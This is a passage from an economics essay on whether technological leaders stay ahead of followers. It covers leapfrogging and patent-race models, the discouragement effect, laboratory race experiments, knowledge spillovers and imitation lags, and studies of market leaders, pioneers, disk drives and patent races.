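Experience can hold a leader back even if it has no monopoly profit to protect. In a 1993 model by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, workers become more productive as their country gains experience with a technology. The leading country has more experience with the old technology, so it can pay higher wages. When a new technology arrives that is better in the long run but worse at first than the old one in experienced hands, the leader stays with the old one.

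In an invented example, a worker in the leading country earns 10 a day and makes 10 units with the old technology, while a worker in the following country earns 5 and makes 5. The cost in both countries is 1 per unit. With the new technology, an inexperienced worker in either country makes 7 units a day, and an experienced one eventually makes 20. Switching would raise the leading country's cost to 1.43 per unit, so its firms keep the old technology. It would lower the following country's cost to 0.71, so its firms switch. Their workers then gain experience with the new technology, and the following country overtakes the leader.

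The overtaking depends on four things:

- The gap in wages must be large. If workers in the following country earned more than 7 a day, the new technology would not let them undercut the leader.
- The new technology must look worse at first to experienced producers, or the leading country would switch too.
- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one. If it allowed the leading country's workers to make 14 units a day from the start, their cost would also be 0.71.
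- The new technology must eventually be much better than the old one.

Each firm in the leading country has good reason to keep using the old technology. A firm's experience with the new one spreads to its neighbours, so a firm that switched early would bear all of the initial losses but get only part of the later benefit. A government could subsidise the new technology until local producers had learned to use it, and a company large enough to keep most of the learning to itself might accept the losses without help. But either would have to identify the right technology while it was still worse than the old one, and many technologies that start out worse never improve.

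## Who works harder, the leader or the follower?

When the follower can still win, both it and the leader must decide how hard to try. Rasmusen calls this the Avis question, after the car-hire company that advertised that the number two tries harder. Intuitively, he notes, the follower may get discouraged, the leader may become smug, or the lead may make no difference. In the models, the answer depends mostly on what the two competitors earn at each size of gap and how much they spend when they are level.

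### Bidding for one patent after another

*The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations* (Vickers, 1986) contrasted two outcomes, increasing dominance and action-reaction, for firms that compete for a series of inventions. Vickers had already modeled such a series in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985). In the model, two firms bid for a series of patents, each on a cheaper production process than the last. The higher bidder becomes the lower-cost producer, even if it was behind before.

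Suppose buyers take 100 − P units at a price of P. The leader's unit cost is 30, the follower's is 40, and the last patent in the series would cut its owner's cost to 20. The most a firm would bid for the patent is its profit if it gets the patent minus its profit if its rival does. The bids depend on whether the firms compete on quantity or price. In quantity competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In price competition, the firm with the lower cost charges just under its rival's cost and takes every customer.

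| | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profits if the leader gets the patent (leader / follower) | 1,111 / 178 | 1,200 / 0 |
| Profits if the follower gets it (leader / follower) | 400 / 900 | 0 / 700 |
| Leader's top bid | 711 | 1,200 |
| Follower's top bid | 722 | 700 |

When firms compete on quantity, the follower narrowly outbids the leader and overtakes it. When they compete on price, whichever firm is behind earns nothing, so the leader pays whatever it must to stay ahead. Buyers don't benefit from the leader's new process, because the price stays just under the follower's cost of 40.

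In both cases, the patent goes to the firm whose victory gives the two firms the higher joint profit. Vickers extends this to a long series of patents, where firms also think about later auctions. If joint profits are always higher when the follower's costs are closer to the leader's, the lead changes hands with every patent. If the follower always earns nothing, the leader wins every patent.

He offers the link to price and quantity competition as a conjecture, and it has exceptions. Under quantity competition, the leader can outbid the follower if the difference in their costs is large enough. Price competition does not guarantee increasing dominance either. In *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987) study firms that compete on price with products of different quality. They find conditions under which the leader stays dominant and others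 under which it is overthrown.

### Why falling behind is discouraging

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled a race in which progress depends partly on luck and both competitors can adjust their effort along the way, unlike an auction, where a single bid settles each patent. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap between them closes.

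Vickers's thesis contains a version simple enough to solve exactly, which he calls a tug-of-war. The prize goes to the first firm to get a given number of steps ahead. A firm's effort is its hazard rate for completing the next step, and the cost of effort rises with its square. If the prize is 100 and a firm needs a lead of three steps to win it, his formulas give these results:

| Position | Value of the position | Effort | Chance of winning |
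|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 84 | 16 | 96% |
| One step ahead | 52 | 32 | 81% |
| Level | 20 | 32 | 50% |
| One step behind | 4.5 | 16 | 19% |
| Two steps behind | 0.5 | 4 | 4% |

The value of a position is what a firm expects to win from there minus what it expects to spend. Each firm's effort equals the value it would gain from one more step. A leader one step ahead would gain 32 by moving another step ahead, while its follower would gain only 16 by drawing level, so the leader works twice as hard. With a two-step lead, it works four times as hard, and the ratio doubles with every further step.

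The follower gains so little from catching up because level firms compete so hard. One of the two will eventually win 100, but their positions are worth only 41 together because they expect to spend the other 59 competing with each other. A leader that pulls further ahead avoids this contest, and both firms can then reduce their effort. Economists call the resulting drop in the follower's effort the discouragement effect. It differs from preemption in that the follower slows down without quitting.

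Rasmusen's model helps to show that the leader works harder to avoid the effort it expects later rounds to take. When one round remains, his leader and follower make exactly the same effort, because the leader is defending what the follower is trying to take. With two rounds left, the leader tries harder, because winning now spares it a hard final round against a rival that has caught up.

When a firm must get a fixed distance ahead to win the prize, a lead of any given length reduces effort more if the firms cover that distance in many small steps instead of a few large ones. As the steps become very small, the contest is over almost as soon as one firm gets ahead. Similarly, a follower in the step-by-step patent race quits sooner when it can hide less of its progress.

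Few real contests are tugs-of-war, as Vickers admits, so he also solved a race with a finish line, in which a firm must complete three steps to win. With a prize of 100, the efforts are:

| Steps left (leader / follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 (level) | 67 | 67 |
| 2 / 2 (level) | 36 | 36 |
| 3 / 3 (level) | 30 | 30 |
| 1 / 2 | 38 | 25 |
| 2 / 3 | 31 | 19 |
| 1 / 3 | 17 | 7 |

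A leader with one step left and a rival one step behind wins about 80 per cent of the time. The leader's effort can depend more on how close its rival is than on how close it is to the finish. Its effort is 31 with two steps left and a follower just behind, but only 17 with one step left and a follower two steps behind.

The main pattern appears in other models too. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) also find that the leader does more research in a two-stage patent race, and that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, which models continuous progress and allows competitors to differ in ability, also finds the discouragement effect in the cases that can be solved exactly.

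### When the race has no finish

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, study two firms whose profits at any time depend on the current gap between them, rather than on winning a final prize. They find that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits minus their spending on effort.

The firms do not cooperate to bring this about. If the leader would lose more from a smaller gap than the follower would gain, the leader has more reason to fight. In that case, joint payoffs are also higher when the gap is wide. Two invented markets show how profits alone can push the gap either way:

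| | Harsh market | Mild market |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profits when level | 1 each | 3 each |
| Yearly profits when one firm is ahead | 4 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Joint profits, level / apart | 2 / 4 | 6 / 5 |
| Leader's loss if the follower draws level | 3 | 1 |
| Follower's gain from drawing level | 1 | 2 |

In the harsh market, the leader has three times as much at stake as the follower, so the gap tends to widen. In the mild market, the follower has twice as much at stake, so the gap tends to close. Budd and colleagues call this the joint-profit effect. The effect resembles the result of Vickers's auction, where the leader kept winning when the loser earned nothing.

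Research costs can change whether the gap widens or narrows. Suppose that in the mild market, each firm spends 2 a year on research when they are level, but only 1 when they are apart. After these costs, each firm keeps 1 when they are level, while the leader keeps 3 and the follower nothing when they are apart. The leader would lose 2 if the follower caught up, and the follower would gain only 1, so the gap tends to widen, even though joint profits before research costs are higher when the firms are level.

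Budd and colleagues attribute such differences in cost partly to how profits change with the gap between the firms. Where a small change in the gap has a large effect on profits, both firms spend heavily, so the gap tends to move elsewhere. They also attribute the differences partly to the ends of the range of possible gaps. A leader that has reached the largest possible gap cannot get further ahead, so it can save effort, and the prospect of that relief makes the last stretch more attractive.

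Their numerical simulations revealed another effect, in which firms' expectations about the gap change their spending in ways that help make those expectations come true. Suppose both firms expect any lead to be short-lived. When they are level, they then have little reason to spend much on getting ahead, so being level costs them little. That gives the follower more reason to catch up and the leader less reason to prevent it, and leads do turn out to be short-lived. In some of these equilibria, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favours the leader. Two markets with the same profits and costs might therefore develop differently because their firms have different expectations.

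The joint-payoff rule is a tendency and doesn't cover every way a lead can grow. In Cabral's model of two research paths, the gap can widen even though joint profits are constant.

### Level rivals in models of economic growth

The economist Philippe Aghion and several co-authors built this kind of competition into a theory of economic growth, in papers including ones from 2001 and 2005. In their step-by-step models, a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake, whereas in Vickers's auction it can leapfrog the leader in one move.

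Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, set out a simple version. Two firms share an industry, and the gap is never more than one step, because a leader that innovates again automatically reveals its previous technology to the follower. The leader therefore has nothing to gain from research and does none. If a level firm earns π₀, a leader π₁ and a follower π₋₁, if the interest rate is ρ, and if followers cannot copy anything else for free, the research efforts satisfy

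- level firms: z₀²/2 + ρz₀ = π₁ − π₀
- follower: z₋₁²/2 + (ρ + z₀)z₋₁ = π₀ − π₋₁ + z₀²/2

Effort z is again a hazard rate, with a cost of z²/2. In the equation for level firms, effort rises with how much more a leader earns than a level firm. The follower's effort depends on how much more it would earn by drawing level and, in the last term, on the value of then being able to compete for the lead.

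At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm that is level with its rival in the harsh market makes an effort of 2.4, while a follower makes an effort of 1.3. In the mild market, both figures are about 1.4. The claim that level rivals innovate most therefore holds clearly when competition between them is fierce, but not in every market. One firm is ahead 79 per cent of the time in the harsh market and 66 per cent of the time in the mild one.

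If tougher competition reduces the profits of firms that are level with each other, those firms do more research to escape the competition. Followers may do less, because drawing level earns them less. This is called the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A patient follower is less discouraged, because drawing level also gives it the chance to become the leader later.

This simple version cannot show whether leaders work harder than followers, because it assumes the leader has no reason to work. The 2001 model allows larger gaps, and Aghion and colleagues report that it gives similar results about competition.

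### How people behave in laboratory races

Aghion and colleagues tested the step-by-step model on students in Zurich. In one experiment, 86 of them played in pairs. Players could pay to raise their chance of moving up one step, and the cost rose with the square of the increase. After each round, a leader received 200 points and a follower none. Tied players split the 200 points in one treatment and got nothing in the other, which represented full competition.

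Full competition raised investment by players who were level with their rivals by about 10 percentage points, or 35 per cent, when each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after any round. When that chance was 80 per cent, the increase was about 6 points, or 28 per cent. Followers invested less under full competition, especially in the shorter games. In a second experiment, 118 students played for 50 rounds in each treatment. Competition left fewer pairs level but produced more innovation overall.

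These results support the predictions about level firms and followers. But leaders could not invest in the first experiment, so it could not test whether leaders or followers work harder.

Harris and Vickers's theory did worse when tested in *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002). Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the follower was far behind. A wide gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the theory predicts. Level players did invest more towards the end, but Zizzo warns that this may have been part of a general, unexplained tendency to invest more as the race went on.

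In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found a pattern closer to the theory. Their 94 participants ran 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each received an extra point, to represent knowledge leaking between rivals. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who tied split it. Players started level or with a gap of two or four points. In the long races, at least one player started from zero, and in the short ones, both started with at least eight points.

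| Position at the start of a round | Theory | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 if at least two points ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 if at least two points behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, level players tried hardest and followers least. But many followers kept investing when they were two points behind, the point at which they were expected to quit, and leaders worked harder than predicted. The followers who persisted rarely won, since players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

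Some followers may have needed practice. In the long races, followers' average effort was 1.10 when those races came first in the session and 0.59 when they came second. The order made almost no difference in the short races, where the averages were 0.97 and 0.95.

Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they received the extra point, and they interpret this to mean that the rival's knowledge encouraged them. But a player received that point only if both players had just invested, so the result may partly reflect a habit of investing.

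Luck may explain why Kassab and Xie's results differ from Zizzo's. In Zizzo's experiment, progress was uncertain, so a follower could always hope for a lucky run. In Kassab and Xie's races, each investment earned a guaranteed number of points, so a follower could catch up only if the leader eased off.

Other experiments suggest that people respond less precisely than the theory assumes. Kassab and Xie describe a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues on races with no fixed end and repeated prizes. Players' behaviour was less sensitive to the details of the game than standard theory predicts. It better fitted a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. Kassab and Xie also cite a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but stopped as they approached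 the finish.

Experiments can separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of being good at research. This is hard to do with real firms because an able firm may both lead and invest heavily. Aghion and colleagues assigned starting positions at random and, in the first experiment, analysed only choices in the opening round. Kassab and Xie compared each person's effort when ahead, level and behind. Their evidence that falling behind reduces effort is therefore fairly good, at least when players know the gap and luck plays no part.

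But the experimenters chose what each position would earn, and those earnings largely determine whether a gap should widen or close in theory. We therefore can't tell from laboratory results whether a particular industry is more like the harsh market or the mild one. The players also knew the costs, the rewards and their rival's position, while companies often know less. Kassab and Xie paid their players an average of 29 Canadian dollars for about two hours. In a real industry, a follower's effort also depends on whether investors will keep paying for it.

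## How fast does a leader's knowledge reach its followers?

A follower that does less research than the leader can still keep pace if it gets some of the leader's knowledge without paying the full cost. Economists call such knowledge a spillover.

Much of the saving comes from knowing what works. Suppose there are five ways to build a new device, each costs 10 to try, and only one succeeds. A firm that tries them in random order needs three attempts on average and spends 30. A rival that has seen the finished device and can tell which way its maker chose spends 10. Even if the rival can't tell, it knows that the device is possible, so it is less likely to give up after two failures. It can also take the device apart, hire engineers who worked on it, or buy a licence. (AI developers have one more route in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.)

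### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled how quickly producers adopt technology that already exists. Let T be the best technology available in theory, which improves at a constant rate λ, and let A be the technology in use. Then

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

where φ is the speed of catch-up. The further practice lags behind, the more there is to adopt, and the faster practice improves. Nelson and Phelps assumed that φ rises with the education of the people who choose production methods, because better-educated American farmers had tended to adopt productive innovations earlier.

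In the long run, the technology in use (A) improves at the same rate as the best technology (T), and the gap between them, (T − A)/A, settles at λ/φ. If the best technology improves by 2 per cent a year (λ) and φ is 8 per cent a year, the best technology ends up 25 per cent better than the technology in use, which lags by about 11 years. If λ rose to 4 per cent a year, the gap would grow to 50 per cent, but the lag would shrink to about ten years. The gap would disappear only if the best technology stopped improving.

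In this model, producers only adopt, and the best technology improves without them. In a race, both sides do research. A version in logarithms allows for this, with L as the leader's capability and F as the follower's:

- leader: d(ln L)/dt = g
- follower: d(ln F)/dt = h + φ(ln L − ln F)

Here g and h are the growth rates that the leader and the follower, respectively, achieve by their own research, and the last term is what the follower gains from the leader's knowledge. The log gap, ln L − ln F, changes at a rate of g − h − φ × (log gap), so it stops changing when it equals (g − h)/φ.

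Suppose g = 1.0, h = 0.6 and φ = 0.8 a year. The log gap settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which makes the leader e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as capable as the follower. Since both then grow at 1.0 a year, the time lead is 0.5 years, or six months. The starting positions affect only how long the gap takes to get there:

| Year | Started level: ratio | Months behind | Started 18 months behind: ratio | Months behind |
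|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.48 | 18 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 3.3 | 2.58 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 4.8 | 2.02 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 5.9 | 1.68 | 6.2 |

The second follower will never overtake the leader, although someone who watched it more than halve its lag over two years might expect it to do so soon. As it gets closer, it has less to copy, and at six months behind, copying adds just enough to make up for its slower research. If it drew level, it would have nothing left to copy and would fall behind again.

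The follower can overtake the leader for good only if h is greater than g. It then passes the leader through its own research, and the old leader becomes the one that copies. The formula leaves out lucky discoveries, which could also put the follower ahead for a while.

Faster copying narrows the gap but does not put the follower ahead. If φ doubles to 1.6, the leader's advantage falls to a factor of 1.28, or three months. Without copying, the log gap would grow by 0.4 a year without limit. Any positive φ prevents that, but the gap can still settle at a very high level. If φ is only 0.1, the leader ends up about 55 times as capable as the follower and four years ahead.

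The formula also takes g and h as fixed, but a change in the gap may change how hard each side works, and automated research could speed up both.

### How long imitation takes

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first systematic measurements of imitation in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product legally cost, on average, about 65 per cent as much as creating it and took about 70 per cent as long. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so these figures are partly based on the innovators' own estimates.

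The discount is smaller than in the example of the five designs, probably because an imitator saves mainly on research. The cost of imitation also included building prototypes, buying plant and equipment, and starting production and marketing. The discount varied widely between products. For about half, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it was no cheaper than innovation.

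Competitors were more likely to enter within four years when imitation was cheaper relative to innovation. Industries in which firms could copy each other cheaply also tended to be less concentrated, a relationship that Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, called "surprisingly close". But innovators routinely launched products that others could copy for two-thirds of the original cost, mostly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

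In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

An early leak can greatly shorten a follower's lag. Suppose a leader takes three years to bring a product to market, and a follower needs 70 per cent as long, or about 25 months. If the follower starts when the leader launches, it finishes 25 months behind. If it learns of the project 15 months after the leader begins and starts at once, it finishes only four months behind. The four-month lag is probably a best case, since a follower that knows what the leader has decided to build does not yet know how it works.

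Using knowledge can take longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the most common delay before one organisation cites another's work. Between firms, this delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Between universities, it averaged three years. These delays probably include the time later researchers took to do and publish their own work, so they don't contradict Mansfield's shorter figures.

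Over the twentieth century, competitors began to enter the markets for new products much sooner. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that, across 46 major product innovations, the time between a product's launch and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for innovations launched in 1967–86. They attribute the fall largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also made entry easier.

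The averages for particular periods are rough because the 46 innovations are spread over a century, but chance is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold fall. It is less clear how much capability gaps shrank, because a competitor can enter a market with a worse product, and 3.4 years may bring more progress in a fast-moving industry than ten years did in a slow one.

### Knowledge that is hard to copy

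Imitation takes longer because firms don't write down everything they know. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words, like an experienced welder's feel for the metal. Other knowledge could be written down, but nobody has published it. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, notes that when a firm's engineers lack some specialised know-how, they often cannot find it in print. They must develop it themselves, which can be slow and expensive, or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for competitors.

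When imitation cost as much as innovation in the 1981 study, it was often because the innovator had better know-how from developing and making related products. Such know-how does not appear in patents, and rivals cannot easily get it for some time.

Firms gain much of this know-how through learning by doing, the improvement that comes from repeated production. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time its total output to date doubles. A leader that has made 8,000 units is three doublings ahead of a follower that has made 1,000, so its unit cost is about half the follower's (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If both then make another 7,000 units, the leader's cost advantage shrinks to 18 per cent. But if lower costs let the leader keep selling eight times as much as the follower, its unit cost stays at about half the follower's. Learning by doing therefore protects a lead best when the leader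 also keeps producing more than its followers.

A new production process is easier to keep secret than a new product, because a rival can buy the product and examine it, while the process may never leave the factory. Yet Mansfield notes in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* that some economists have suggested innovators keep less of the benefit from new processes than from new products. Firms' behaviour still suggests that processes are worth hiding. In 1974, seven major American chemical firms expected to rely mainly on exports to exploit 83 per cent of their entirely new processes abroad, but only 4 per cent of their entirely new products. Exporting let them keep the process at home. Firms told Mansfield that process technology was harder to control once it had gone abroad, because they could not easily tell whether a foreign firm was copying it illegally.

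Patents slow imitators less than one might expect. In the 1981 study, competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented innovations within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent overall, and by about 30 per cent for drugs, 10 per cent for chemicals, and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Patents do more for drugs because rivals can often work out a drug's composition cheaply and start making it. Of the 33 products with estimates, a patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 and at least doubled it for six.

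These effects are modest partly because competitors can get round many patents, as Levin, Klevorick and colleagues point out in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (2013), a reprint of a 1987 paper. Other patents give little protection because their owners must meet strict requirements to prove them valid or infringed. A patent can even help imitators, because the owner has to disclose the invention. Mansfield reports that patenting would have made imitation cheaper and quicker for two of the unpatented products in the 1981 study.

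### Why followers need research of their own

A published result is of little use to a firm that cannot understand it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define "absorptive capacity" as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. Doing research therefore helps a firm learn from others as well as produce its own inventions. Education has a similar effect in Nelson and Phelps's model, where it raises φ, the rate at which the gap between the technology in use and the best available technology closes.

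A follower that saves money by doing less research may therefore both discover less itself and learn less from the leader. If the follower in the example with a six-month lag halved h from 0.6 to 0.3 while φ stayed at 0.8, its lag would settle at 10.5 months. If its ability to learn also halved, so that φ fell to 0.4, the lag would settle at 21 months, and the leader would be almost six times as capable as the follower.

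Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, show that spillovers can encourage research. The more there is to learn from rivals, the more a firm gains from absorptive capacity, which it builds by doing its own research. Economists had traditionally expected spillovers to discourage research, because a firm gains less from a discovery that its rivals can use. Cohen and Levinthal found that spillovers were associated with more research in two groups of industries in their data on American firms, but they did not regard this as a direct test of their model.

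Even a follower that can absorb spillovers narrows the gap only if it learns more from the leader than the leader learns from it. In the laboratory races that Kassab and Xie ran, the leader and the follower got the same extra point for leaked knowledge, so spillovers brought both closer to the finish but left the gap unchanged. The catch-up formula assumes instead that knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower.

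The formula also assumes that a follower gains more from the leader's knowledge the further behind it falls. That may be true up to a point, but a firm very far behind may lack the staff, equipment or background knowledge to use the leader's latest results. Suppose that copying can add at most 0.3 a year to the follower's growth. With g = 1.0 and h = 0.6, the follower needs 0.4 a year from copying to keep pace, so the log gap never settles. It eventually grows by 0.1 a year, even though the follower is still learning from the leader.

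## Did leaders stay ahead in past races between firms and between states?

Luck alone can keep a company at the top of its market for 20 years, so a lead that long does not prove that the company is hard to beat. Suppose a leader's market share is 10 percentage points above its nearest rival's, and each year a coin toss decides whether the gap widens or narrows by two points. Neither firm is better, and the leader can do nothing to defend its position. Even so, the rival has only a 21 per cent chance of drawing level within 15 years, and a 36 per cent chance within 30. Many gaps widen in the first few years, and those take a long time to close.

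### Leadership compared with luck

*Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) compares real industries with a random walk of this kind. Followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler held that market leaders tend to last because their capabilities change only slowly. Economists in Schumpeter's tradition held that leaders soon fall. Sutton points out that both camps could cite the same 20-year lead as evidence, because neither had said how long a lead should last if nothing special protected or threatened it.

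Sutton collected yearly market shares for 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, from 1974 to 1999. Japan suited the study because leading firms there rarely merged, and mergers would have distorted the market-share data. Large firms' shares moved by more points than small firms' shares, but not in proportion to their size. A firm with 40 per cent of a market typically gained or lost about twice as many points in a year as a firm with 10 per cent. Sutton used these fluctuations to simulate how often the second-largest firm would overtake the leader by chance.

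| Years since the start | Industries where the number two had overtaken the leader | Expected by chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

After 15 years, 34 of the 45 leaders had never fallen behind their original rival. Chance alone would have left about 30 in front, and 34 is well within the range chance could produce, so this result does not strongly support Chandler. However, leaders were overtaken less often than chance could easily explain for two of the four starting years Sutton tried.

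Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had already changed places once. If the two firms had equal prospects after that, they would have an even chance of changing places again in the second half of the remaining period, however volatile the industry. About nine pairs should therefore have done so, but only five did. A result that low would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The firm that got ahead may have had some real advantage, although 18 industries are too few to be confident. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders last longer than the benchmark predicts in at least some industries.

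Sutton found no common reason why market shares moved more in some industries than in others, and the pace of innovation does not explain the difference. Shares in the cash register industry swung wildly as electronic machines replaced electromechanical ones and computer networks then replaced those. Margarine makers also launched new varieties constantly, but their shares barely moved because rivals immediately copied every success.

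Even within one industry, a lead could be safe at one time and fragile at another. Japanese brewers spent the late 1970s competing over the shapes and sizes of bottles and cans, and nobody gained much. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Sutton suggests that the brewers had different beliefs about which of these ideas would work, beliefs that an outside economist could hardly have measured beforehand. In photocopiers, the third-largest firm gradually caught up with the leader through better technology, and the two then shared first place for 15 years.

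Sutton's data end in 1999, and American leaders seem to have become harder to displace since then. James Bessen and colleagues, in *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020), found that the rate at which rivals displaced leading firms rose for several decades after 1970 but was sharply lower after 2000. They linked the fall partly to dominant firms' heavy investment in software. A change in the displacement rate is more informative than a long lead, because a steady amount of luck would not change the rate. But the rate would also fall if gaps between firms had widened or markets had become calmer, even if leaders were no better at defending their positions.

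### What happened to the pioneers

The leader of a market may not have been the first firm in it, although marketing researchers thought for years that it usually was. Much of their evidence came from PIMS, a large business database in which pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent and almost half led their markets.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified two problems with this evidence. The database included only firms that had survived, so pioneers that had gone out of business did not count against pioneering. It also relied on firms to say whether they were pioneers, and 52 per cent said they were, including firms that competed directly with each other. This second problem gets worse over time, because a successful follower may come to believe it was first once the real pioneer has disappeared.

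Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from articles and books, looking especially for accounts written when each market was new. Magazines of the 1960s described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, although a modern reader would probably think of McDonald's instead. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer, was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which some researchers had thought was the first.

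For 36 of the categories, they could compare the first firm to sell the product with the firm that led when the market began to grow quickly:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling the product under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still market leader | 11% | More than half |

Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 per cent, nearly double the average for all pioneers, so leaving out the failures exaggerates the advantage of going first. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changed more, failed 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other goods.

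On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. This does not show that waiting is safer, because the early leaders include only firms that had already beaten their rivals, while firms count as pioneers whether or not they succeeded. A fair test would compare pioneers with all the firms that entered 13 years later, including those that never became leaders.

The results also depend on how researchers define each market. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer of copying machines and Xerox as a follower. In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered a separate product, the plain-paper copier. If they are right, five of the 36 pioneers still led their markets instead of four, which raises the share from 11 to 14 per cent. That change is modest, but defining many markets narrowly could make pioneers look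 much more successful.

Once a firm had won a market, it could keep it for a very long time. Of 25 brands that led American consumer markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, according to a survey in the magazine *Advertising Age*. Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 12 of these markets, and the long-lived leader was the pioneer in only one, Crisco shortening. (The survey may overstate how long leads last if the magazine chose brands that its readers in 1983 would still recognise.)

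Lieberman and Montgomery review many other studies, most of which find that early entrants have larger market shares. Even among money-market funds, which are easy to copy, the first fund of a given kind had an average share of 29 per cent, the second 19 per cent and the third 6 per cent. Early entrants are less reliably ahead on profits. One of these studies found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher in the long run. The evidence on survival is mixed.

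It is also hard to tell whether these firms did well because they were early. Lieberman and Montgomery note that a skilled firm may be more willing to go first and would probably have succeeded anyway.

### New generations of disk drives

A larger market share does not necessarily mean better technology, so studies of market leaders only partly show whether technological leads last. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) provides a more direct test. It studied the hard disk drive industry because racing is unusually easy to identify there, and found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern remained after accounting for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms.

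Lerner's result fits Reinganum's model, in which the challenger invests more, but not Harris and Vickers's, in which the leader does. The effect was weaker among firms for which strategy probably mattered less, such as those that made drives for their own computers, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause. Timing may also have contributed. A firm that has just launched the best drive on the market is unlikely to launch another straight away, so its followers could seem more innovative even if every firm were working equally hard.

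Igami, an economist at Yale, used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how much the replacement effect delayed innovation by established firms. These firms were slower to innovate than new ones, even though they could do so much more cheaply and had strong reasons to keep new firms out. Igami attributes at least 51 per cent of the delay to their reluctance to take sales from their own older products, though the figure depends on his model of how the firms made decisions.

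Leads were more durable within a generation of disk drives than between generations. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models this pattern and finds support for it in industry data from 1977 to 1997. In a mature generation, the leaders stay in front and a small firm with a good idea licenses it, whereas a small firm that pioneers a new generation sells the product itself. This resembles the model of leapfrogging between countries, where the leader's experience is worth most while the technology stays the same.

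### Patent races that end within months

Patent races are hard to observe because the losing firm normally gets no patent. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) identifies races from patent examiners' rejections. An application is usually secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and names the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million patent office documents for such rejections, and counted two applications as a race if the firms filed them within 18 months of each other.

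By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents are in a race. The share is highest in computing, at 15.7 per cent, and lowest in biotechnology, at 4.9 per cent. Some of the firms may not have known they had a rival, so in some of these races perhaps neither side was trying to beat the other.

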